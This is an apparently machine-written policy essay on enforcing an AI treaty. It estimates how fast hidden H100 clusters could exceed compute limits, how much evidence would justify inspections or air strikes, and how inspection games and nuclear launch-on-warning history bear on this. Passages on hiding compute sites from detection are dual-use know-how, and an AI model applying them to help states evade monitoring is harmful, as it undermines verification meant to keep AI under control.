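# Response speed, false alarms and escalation in enforcing an AI treaty

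## What an AI treaty would enforce and how much time enforcement has

Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would stop or slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. They mainly fear that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could escape human control and even cause human extinction. No such agreement is in force, but some of the drafts are specific enough about what they would forbid to estimate how long the other parties would have to stop a state that cheated.

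### What the drafts would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published one of the most detailed draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would control AI mainly by controlling computer chips. Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. These are expensive and come from a handful of factories, so governments can count and monitor them, which they cannot easily do with software.

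The central rule limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs, used in training. Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. Further training of an existing model, called post-training, has a lower limit of 10^23, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and better AI chips, because a better method achieves the same capability with fewer operations.

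Other proposals set different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four of them limit total training compute, with the MIRI draft setting the limit at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25 and the remaining two at 10^27. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, so a hidden site that exceeds the strictest within days might need years to exceed the loosest.

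A state that cheated inside a monitored facility would have to do so in front of inspectors. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors would work alongside data-centre staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. Cheating at hidden sites would be harder to detect, because the signs would come from satellite images, electricity records, chip sales, intelligence sources and whistleblowers, and most of these provide only hints that need checking.

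### Where the talks stand

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 that was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and the Geneva channel had not continued after the change of administration in Washington.

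President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). At a September summit in Washington, they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

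Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that its purpose was for the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this, and adds that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge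 of military AI*, 2026).

None of these steps limits training, chips or research. The incident channel comes closest to enforcement, because a worried government can use it to ask a question before doing anything more drastic.

### The time condition

Detecting a treaty violation achieves little if nobody responds to it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument about arms control in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". If a state considering cheating expects no effective response, even excellent inspection will not deter it. Much of the technical work on AI agreements still concentrates on detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis there and acknowledge that they leave the response unspecified.

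For AI there is also the matter of doing it in time. Breakout time is the time a violator needs from starting a prohibited AI project to reaching the result the agreement forbids. Detection time runs from the start of the violation until another party has a sign of it. Response time runs from that first sign until a response stops or slows the violation, and it has three parts: checking the sign, deciding what to do, and waiting for the measure to take effect. Enforcement succeeds only if

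detection + checking + decision + effect < breakout time.

The terms on the left add up, so a delay in one can easily cancel a gain in another. Finding a site a week sooner by satellite doesn't speed up the response if a council spends that week debating.

The parties can also lengthen the time a violator would need. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their draft agreement leaves too many chips in existence, so a country that openly flouted it could move quickly. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on verification and the will to enforce. This choice is defensible, but it leaves much less time for slow diplomacy.

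### Two hidden sites

Two imaginary sites give a sense of the numbers: one with 1,000 H100-class chips and one with 10,000. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The smaller site then performs 4 × 10^17 operations per second, and the time it needs to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling is

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

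The larger site needs a tenth of that, just under three days. The same division gives the times for the other limits.

| Limit (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (MIRI draft, post-training) | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^24 (MIRI draft, all training) | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^25 (one other proposal) | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 (two other proposals) | 79 years | 8 years |

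Most of the assumptions favour the violator. The clock starts when the chips are installed and the code and data are ready, and there are no breakdowns or failed runs. A real project would spend months on construction and small experiments. It would be in breach for much of that time, because an undeclared cluster of 17 H100s is already a violation under the MIRI draft, so other states might well find the site before the big run began. But the assumed chip speed may be too low. Scher and colleagues estimate the cost of training by assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the hardware's rated speed. An H100 would then manage about 10^15 operations per second, and the two times would fall to about 12 days and about 28 hours.

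Crossing the ceiling breaches the agreement but does not necessarily produce a dangerous system. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the ceiling, and MIRI counts about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much training a dangerous system would take. A violator could therefore probably exceed the ceiling by some margin before its system became dangerous, but no government could say how wide that margin is. A response on day five would come too late to prevent the larger site's breach but might still prevent the harm. It might also come too late for that, because the violator can copy a finished model, which is a file, to another location before anyone reaches the building.

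The faster site, with 10,000 H100s, is also easier to see. It draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an automated classifier using satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and none below. A 1,000-chip site uses the same kind of cooling units as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the sites. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, and they estimate that roughly a million AI chips cannot be traced to an owner. Their 10,000-chip detection figure rests on a single piece of open research, so intelligence agencies may do better.

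The larger site would probably show up on a satellite image, but its run takes less than three days, and the MIRI draft gives an accused state five days just to answer an inquiry. Enforcers would have a month to act against the smaller site, but most of that month could pass before anyone noticed the site.

Open defiance would be detected immediately but would leave less time to respond. A state that expelled the inspectors from a monitored facility with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

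### Why the time gets shorter

These times are for a fixed number of operations. The drafters are worried about capability, though, and the number of operations needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that it falls about threefold each year. Suppose training a certain model takes 10^24 FLOP today. At that rate, the smaller site could train an equally capable model in about 10 days instead of 29 after one year, and in about 3 days after two. The larger site's time would fall from 69 hours to 23, and then to 8.

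The estimate is from early 2024, and progress may well have sped up since. If the rate were sixfold a year, the smaller site would need 5 days after one year and 19 hours after two. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required operations about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A violator who secretly made a similar advance could have a much shorter breakout time than anyone else believed.

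Progress of this kind also makes detection harder. At threefold a year, 1,000 chips can do after about two years what 10,000 chips do today, and a 1,000-chip site is much harder to spot from the air. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first as the required computing power shrinks. The parties could lower the ceiling every year to keep up, but they would then have to watch ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. This is their main reason for restricting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. If the restrictions worked, progress would be slower than threefold a year, but they would do little about a state that continued the research in secret. Scher and colleagues also expect that AI systems able to do AI research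 could speed progress up sharply, and a violator with such systems might improve its methods during the run.

### Two ways to be wrong

With a deadline of days or weeks, governments would often have to act on incomplete evidence, and they could make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a sign of a violation when there is none. For example, a steady 10-megawatt load might be a secret AI site, but it might also be a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. A missed violation is a real one that the other parties fail to detect or fail to act on in time. More checking makes a false alarm less likely, but it leaves less time to respond effectively.

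How much harm each error does depends on the response. Asking a question through an incident channel or demanding an inspection does little harm if the suspicion is wrong and is very unlikely to start a war, but it leaves the chips running. Sanctions do more harm, though governments can lift them, and they usually take months or years to change what a state does. Sabotage or an air strike might end a run within hours, but governments cannot undo the bombing of a data centre, and the state that owned it may retaliate. The MIRI draft would permit such attacks as a last resort. Under another proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would deter each other from bidding for dominance in AI by threatening sabotage. The measures most likely to meet the deadline are therefore the ones that do the most damage when the evidence is wrong, and a government considering them has to decide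 how probable a violation must be to justify the risk.

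## How strong the evidence must be before acting

### A threshold for each response

A government that suspects a violation needs to know how probable it must be before a given response does more good than harm. That probability is the response's evidence threshold. Let B be the harm that the response prevents when the violation is real, minus the damage the response itself does. Let C be the harm it causes when the alarm is false. If the violation is real with probability p, acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It beats doing nothing when

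pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C ÷ (B + C).

Suppose an air strike on a real violator prevents twice as much harm as a strike on an innocent site causes, so that B = 2 and C = 1. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 3, or about 33%. If a government struck only sites with exactly that probability of being violators, about two thirds of its strikes would destroy innocent sites. The harm prevented would still equal the harm caused, on average, because each justified strike prevents twice as much harm as a mistaken one causes.

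Only the ratio of B to C matters, and the answer moves a long way with it. The values below are illustrative.

| Case | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike, starting values | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| The strike prevents only half as much harm | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The site, if innocent, runs systems for hospitals and banks | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| The violation is ten times as dangerous | 20 | 1 | 5% |
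| Demand for an inspection instead of a strike | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2% |

B also depends on when the strike lands. A strike that lands after the violator has copied the finished model elsewhere prevents almost no harm, so B falls towards zero and the threshold rises towards 100%. Governments also usually have options between a strike and doing nothing. If demanding an inspection would prevent 1.5 of the 2 units of harm and do almost no harm itself, the strike would prevent only 0.5 more, and its threshold would rise from 33% to 67%. A mistaken pause does little harm if governments can lift it, so the threshold for a pause can be far lower than for a strike.

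### Why one alarm is weak evidence

Most sites that set off an alarm will be innocent because violators are rare. Suppose that one of 1,000 sites with a heavy, steady power load hides a prohibited AI project. A detection method that flags 90% of violators and 5% of innocent sites will probably flag that site, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 999. The probability that any one flagged site is the violator is about 0.9 ÷ 50.9, or 1.8%.

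Further alarms quickly strengthen the case for guilt if they are independent, meaning that an innocent site that set off the first alarm is no more likely than any other innocent site to set off the next. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 999, and each alarm multiplies them by 90% ÷ 5% = 18. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a sign points to guilt.

| Independent alarms at one site | One violator per 1,000 sites | One violator per 10,000 sites |
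|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 24% | 3% |
| 3 | 85% | 37% |
| 4 | 99% | 91% |

If the threshold for striking is a 33% probability of violation, a government should not strike after two alarms but could after three. If violators are ten times rarer, three alarms barely meet the threshold.

One in 1,000 is a reasonable guess at the starting odds for the larger of the two hidden sites, which has 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, though this probably leaves out many in China. Smelters, chemical plants and large hospitals draw similar amounts of power, as do many of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres are at least as large as the smaller site, which has 1,000 chips, so its starting odds are probably worse. Both guesses assume that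 at least one state is violating the treaty, and if none is, every alarm is false.

Treating the two alarms as independent is a strong assumption. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, distinguishes in its 2022 safeguards glossary between random errors, which shrink when inspectors repeat a measurement, and systematic errors, which don't. Similarly, a second alarm can repeat the first one's error if both have the same cause. A paper mill that looks suspicious in electricity records will probably also look suspicious in an infrared image, because the electricity ends up as heat. Suppose that, among sites that have already set off the first alarm, the infrared image raises a second at 95% of violators and 60% of innocent sites. The likelihood ratio of the second alarm is then 1.6 instead of 18, and the probability of a violation rises from 1.8% to 2.8% instead of 24%.

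Human sources can overlap too. Three intelligence agencies that all rely on one informant have only one piece of evidence between them. Treating such reports as independent contributed to the false case against Iraq in 2003. An analyst who counts reports without tracing their sources can easily mistake a 3% probability of a violation for an 85% probability.

### What a deadline does to the threshold

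During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked out when a tester should stop collecting evidence. In his sequential test, the tester updates the odds that a problem is real after every observation. The tester accepts that the problem is real if the odds rise above an upper limit, drops the case if they fall below a lower limit, and otherwise makes another observation. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

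In the example above, the odds start at 1 to 999 and a strike requires odds of at least 1 to 2, so the evidence has to multiply them by about 500. Two alarms multiply them by 324, which falls short, and three multiply them by 5,832, which is more than enough. A clean result multiplies the odds by 10% ÷ 95%, or about 0.1, so an alarm followed by a clean check leaves the probability at 0.2%, up from 0.1% at the start.

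Wald's test assumes that each further observation carries the same penalty. For a treaty violation, the penalty depends on how close the violator is to finishing. Suppose a government thinks a violation is 50% probable and could run one more check, which again detects 90% of violations and has a 5% false alarm rate. With B = 2 and C = 1, the expected gain from striking now is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The expected gain from waiting and striking only if the result is positive is 0.45 × 2 − 0.025 × 1 = 0.875, provided that the violator cannot finish in the meantime. The government should wait, even though 50% is well above the 33% threshold for striking. It should strike at once only if it is more than 83% sure, because then even a negative result would leave the probability above 33% and the check could not change the decision.

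Waiting is worth less if the violator might finish during the check. The same calculation gives the probability above which striking immediately is the better choice.

| Chance that the violator finishes during the check | Strike without waiting if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 75% | 38% |
| 100% | 33% |

Suppose that checking either of the two hidden sites takes a day, the government does not know how far the run has got, and the harm occurs when the run reaches the MIRI draft's ceiling. The larger site's run takes under three days, so it has about a 35% chance of finishing during the check, and the government should strike without waiting if it is more than 54% confident that the site is violating the treaty. The smaller site's run is slower and has only about a 3% chance of finishing during the check, so the government should be more than 78% confident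 before striking without waiting.

A deadline can force a decision on weaker evidence, but a strike is still not worthwhile if the probability of a violation is below C ÷ (B + C). The deadline only removes the reason to demand a higher probability, which is that waiting could bring better evidence. Faster checking restores that reason, so saving an hour in verification may prevent a mistaken attack as well as a missed violation. Nuclear missile warnings are the extreme case, since officers have had only minutes to decide whether a warning was an error.

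### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The IAEA has turned similar trade-offs into working rules. It starts from a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It then estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

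These conversion times guide how often inspectors visit. Under the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated material that a state could use directly in a weapon, three months for irradiated material and one year for material that needs further enrichment or processing in a reactor. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could therefore have shaped it into components about three weeks before the next one. The conversion time leaves out transport and final assembly, so the real gap is smaller. Even so, the most developed inspection system has a detection goal for this material that is longer than the step it is meant to interrupt.

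The agency also chooses its error rates in advance. It plans for a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of detection, depending on the case. It keeps the false alarm rate low so that inspectors do not have to investigate too many discrepancies. In 2001 it set that rate at 5% or less, and in 2022 it gave 1% as a typical value. A 5% rate would be intolerable if every alarm led to a strike. Inspectors can accept such rates because an alarm leads to more questions, and they first look for an innocent explanation, such as a bookkeeping error.

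How many items the inspectors check follows from the detection goal. If a store holds N items, a violator has to remove D of them to have enough, and the inspectors accept a probability β of missing the theft, they need to check

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

items at random. The formula works for chips too. In a declared stock of 100,000 AI chips, inspectors who want a 90% chance of noticing that 1,000 have gone need to check only 230. To notice the loss of 17 chips, enough for the smallest cluster that would breach the MIRI draft, they need to check about 12,700. This assumes that they recognise a missing or fake chip whenever they look at one, and it says nothing about chips that a state never declared. For a declared stock, though, strong evidence is cheap unless the permitted cluster is very small.

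### When the violator adapts

The calculations so far assume fixed detection rates, but a state that knows the rules will choose the violation least likely to be detected. Inspection games, which are game-theoretic models of an inspector and a possible violator, account for this choice. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious work on them in the early 1960s.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the basic condition for deterrence. If a state gains d from a violation that nobody detects and loses b from one that somebody does, it will comply only if the probability of detection exceeds

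d ÷ (b + d).

If the gain from a violation is twice the penalty, the inspector must detect at least 67% of violations to deter them. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the inspector must detect at least 90%, the highest of the IAEA's standard levels. A government that expects ASI to make it dominant might put the gain even higher, and then 90% detection would not deter it. Violations detected too late count as undetected here, so a faster response deters in the same way as better detection.

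False alarms weaken deterrence because they harm states that comply, which makes compliance less attractive. Suppose a state gains twice as much from undetected cheating as it loses if caught, a fifth of inspections at innocent sites produce a false alarm, and each false alarm harms an innocent state nearly as much as being caught would harm a guilty one. The detection rate needed to deter cheating then rises from 67% to about 73%. However, Avenhaus also shows that an inspector can try too hard to avoid false alarms. A stricter standard of proof produces fewer of them but misses more violations, and below a certain false alarm rate a state gains by cheating. The inspector does best to choose that rate, announce it credibly in advance and always inspect. If the inspector instead decides each time whether to inspect, the state will sometimes cheat, because an inspector confident of compliance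 would save the effort of inspecting. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, likewise find that this kind of public commitment is a natural fit for inspection problems.

A violator can also time its cheating to delay detection. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) models a year with two surprise visits and a thorough inspection at the end, in which the violator gains more with each day before detection. The violator therefore does best to start at the beginning of the year or just after a visit. If false alarms are ignored, it complies when the penalty at least equals the gain from four months of undetected cheating. If each visit misses half of all violations, the penalty must match six months' gain. Avenhaus and Morton Canty had found the same best inspection times in 2005 for inspectors who plan each visit only after the previous one.

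Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when they schedule visits. This assumes that inspectors clear up each false alarm and the year then goes on as before. That assumption is reasonable when the response is a visit that turns out to be unnecessary, but not when it is the bombing of a data centre that turns out to have complied with the treaty, because governments can't undo the damage.

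The assumption that a violator's gains grow steadily may not fit AI either. A training run is worth little to the violator until it is nearly finished, and afterwards the gain may be irreversible. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, by Canty, Daniel Rothenstein and Avenhaus, has a closer model, in which the inspector must detect a violation within a critical time for the agreement to achieve its purpose. For a 10,000-chip site that time could be under three days, far too short to rely on occasional visits.

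States can also make the table of alarms less reliable by adapting to it. A state that hides its chips in a working paper mill with a 10-megawatt load reduces the likelihood ratio of electricity records to about 1. It might also build harmless lookalikes to keep inspectors busy. If other governments announce that they need three independent signs before acting, it will try to leave only two. Committing to a threshold is still useful, but inspectors should add some random checks at sites that have raised no alarm.

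### Signs of a hidden AI project

Nobody has measured how often chip purchases, power use or hiring would reveal a deliberately hidden AI project, or how often they would cast suspicion on an innocent one. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a critique of the MAIM proposal, gives a hypothetical example of each error. In the false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares sabotage, but China is planning a national cloud computing service. In the missed violation, US agencies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model design.

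Buying ten thousand chips, as in the stockpile example, proves little. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so ten thousand is about 0.05% of the total. Many companies buy that many for permitted purposes, and a careful violator would buy in small lots through intermediaries. A large purchase would be more suspicious if the buyer had no customers.

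The physical signs of a small site also fit many innocent buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers, which a 1,000-chip site would use, so 30,000 in a million buildings would match. A 100-chip site needs only ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of commercial buildings have. Even if every hidden site had these units, finding them would multiply the odds that a building contains a hidden site by only about 2.3.

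Finding computers with these methods also doesn't establish a violation, which depends on what the computers do. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. A lack of signs doesn't prove that a state is complying, either. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out that a state might generate power covertly. They estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of some naval reactors. They add that some ways of finding underground construction cannot distinguish a data centre from anything else underground.

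Hiring is even weaker evidence, since permitted AI work needs the same engineers. But people can describe what a project is for, which power readings don't show. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues warn that developers increasingly spread training over many small clusters, which makes inspections for hidden clusters less effective. Whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work. Evidence from these sources is also more likely to be independent of satellite images and electricity records. A suspicious power load, a gap in the chip records and a credible insider's account would together come much closer to the 85% in the table than three measurements of a site's heat.

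Arnold argues more broadly that even good tracking of chips and data centres would not reveal how close a rival is to superintelligence. Progress also comes from algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, and it may come in bursts. He cites DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Development is also harder to follow when it is spread over many laboratories, and a rival may spread false information. The spying needed to find out more can provoke a crisis.

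This is a stronger objection to MAIM than to a treaty with a fixed limit. MAIM requires a government to judge how near its rival is to dominance, while the MIRI draft requires it to establish that a site has too many undeclared chips or has exceeded a set number of operations, which an inspector can check. Arnold also describes a frightened government as choosing between waiting for more information and attacking. A treaty could offer several responses in between, each requiring less evidence than an attack.

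### Who decides how much doubt to accept

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked to inspect the sites of seven suspicious tremors a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

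Changes in the number of inspections the United States proposed support him. It suggested 20 in 1960, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. In early 1963 it went from 10 or 12 to seven within weeks, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time. Better seismology could explain part of the fall since 1960, but it could hardly explain a cut of that size in a few weeks. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov denied that the number of inspections had any scientific basis, according to the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*.

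President Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, still found a technical way to narrow the gap. In a *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he pointed out that 73% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He proposed keeping Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two that the Americans could use only in the Kuriles. He thought this would deter secret tests about as well as five that could be used anywhere. The extra inspections would go where false alarms were most common and there was least to spy on. An AI treaty could similarly allow additional inspections of commercial data centres and cryptocurrency mines, with a tighter quota for military sites.

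On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and the talks turned from a comprehensive ban to a treaty that left out underground tests, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union had complained in 1961 that the West wanted inspections so that it could send in "NATO spies".

That complaint matters for how governments interpret a refusal to admit inspectors. If 90% of violators and 30% of innocent states would refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3. It would raise the probability of a violation from 24% to 49%, which is enough to cross a 33% threshold but far from proof.

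Daley expects AI verification to face the same conflict. More access reduces doubt but exposes secrets. If the parties restrict access to protect those secrets, domestic opponents of an agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand still more access. Reducing false alarms therefore has political drawbacks, and the parties may prefer to tolerate more of them.

They will also disagree about B and C. A state that attacks a rival's data centre suffers only part of the damage if it is mistaken. Suppose a mistaken strike does 1 unit of damage to the world as a whole, of which the attacker suffers only 0.4. With B = 2, the attacker's own threshold is 17%, half the threshold for the world as a whole. The attacker might also gain from crippling an innocent competitor, and would then have reason to attack without any evidence. This is a good reason for the parties to agree in advance, as Daley suggests,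 on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

### When both errors could be catastrophic

Arnold says the risks of underestimating and overestimating a rival could both be existential. A missed violation might lead to the loss of human control over AI, and a mistaken strike might start a nuclear war. Nobody has good estimates of either probability, so the formula may not be useful.

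Two enormous losses do not break it by themselves, because it needs only their ratio. If B and C are equally large, the threshold is 50%. The trouble comes from not knowing the ratio. Let q be the chance that a real violation ends in catastrophe if nobody acts, s the chance that a strike would prevent this, and r the chance that a strike starts a catastrophic war, whether or not the violation is real. If both catastrophes are equally bad and smaller harms are left out, B is sq − r and C is r. A strike is then worthwhile when

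p > r ÷ (s × q).

If q is 10% and s is 50%, a 1% risk of war gives a threshold of 20%, and a 3% risk gives 60%. If the risk is 5% or more, no evidence would justify the strike. Well-informed people could easily disagree about the risk of war across that whole range, and they disagree at least as much about q. The objection is therefore right that the formula cannot give a trustworthy threshold for a strike on a nuclear power.

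A government can often decide whether to strike without a precise estimate of the probability of a violation. If the probability is somewhere between 2% and 25%, and every plausible estimate of the harms from striking wrongly and from failing to strike puts the threshold above 30%, it should not strike. A government that refuses to use probabilities still has to choose. If it declines to strike when it is 60% sure of a violation, it is acting as if a mistaken strike were at least one and a half times as bad as a justified one is good. Once someone states that ratio, others can ask whether it is reasonable. A rule such as "avoid the worst possible outcome" does not help, because the worst outcome of either choice is catastrophic.

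The reply is weaker when the ranges overlap, say a probability between 20% and 60% and a threshold between 30% and 80%. Officials who want to strike can then pick the figures that suit them, and a precise calculation may make their case look stronger than it is. Parties to a treaty could limit this by defining the standard as kinds of evidence, such as signs from at least two unrelated sources plus a refused inspection, instead of a percentage. Such a rule is cruder than the formula but would be harder for officials to bend during a crisis.

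## Nuclear alert postures and their false alarms

Nuclear-armed states have had to plan for using force on uncertain evidence, with far less time than an AI treaty would probably allow. Since the late 1970s, American war plans have included launch on warning, which means firing land-based missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the first warhead lands. To make this possible, the missiles are kept in a hair-trigger posture, which means crews can launch them within minutes of a warning and have little time to check it. Russia appears to have a similar posture, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

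### From sensor to launch order

A missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Infrared satellites detect the heat of the engines soon after launch, and ground radars then pick up the missiles. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so something that fools one will probably not fool the other.

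*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the three stages of conference that could follow a warning signal at the time. First, duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" to judge whether the signals could be a threat. One post belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which assessed warnings, and another to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and aircraft prepared to take off. The last stage was a "missile attack conference", which included the president.

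Analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A rough calculation with Cold War figures shows why. The early-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, so they confirmed an attack about halfway through a missile's flight. A 1975 RAND report in the National Security Archive's collection estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If the president waited for the radars, that left

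30 − 15 − 7 = 8 minutes

for the conferences and the decision. If a submarine's missile took 15 minutes to arrive, the same eight minutes also had to cover detection.

### Why states keep missiles ready to launch

The other side knows where the missile silos are, and a large attack might destroy most of the missiles in them. Launch on warning is meant to make such an attack pointless. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that it would make attacking the American silos risky and unattractive for the Soviet Union. In office he supported adding the option to the war plan.

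The National Security Archive's documents also record early objections. Around 1960, National Security Council analysts pointed out that a government can recall bombers but not missiles. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. In 1979 Colonel William Odom, a member of President Carter's White House staff, argued that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos".

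McNamara's alternative was a force that could retaliate after absorbing an attack. Submarines now provide much of that ability. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, calculated that if Russia destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles, about 1,050 warheads would remain on submarines. Launching early would therefore save only about 30% of the 1,500 warheads he counted.

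A president might still feel pressure to act early if an attack could kill the country's leaders or cut their links to the submarines. The United States has airborne command posts and a legal line of succession partly for this reason. Russian leaders have less time. Postol (2022) estimates that Russian radars would give seven or eight minutes' warning of a submarine-launched missile. If Russian missiles need as long as American ones to get clear, the leaders would have almost no time to decide. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if they lost contact with their leaders and detected nuclear explosions. It reduced the need to launch early but left fewer people to notice a mistake.

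Wright wants the United States to remove launch on warning from its war plans. He thinks it is absurd to claim that 1,500 surviving warheads would deter Russia but 1,050 would not. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested, recommends keeping the option because it makes an attacker less certain of success. The study notes that American policy does not rely on launch on warning, and proposes reducing the pressure to decide quickly by making forces and communications harder to destroy.

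Officials have also defended the present posture by warning of a "re-alerting race", in which two sides that had taken their missiles off alert might each rush to put them back on alert in a crisis and alarm the other. Wright replies that neither side would need to do this if the war plans no longer included launch on warning. This argument holds only if each side believes that the other has changed its plans, which are secret.

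### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

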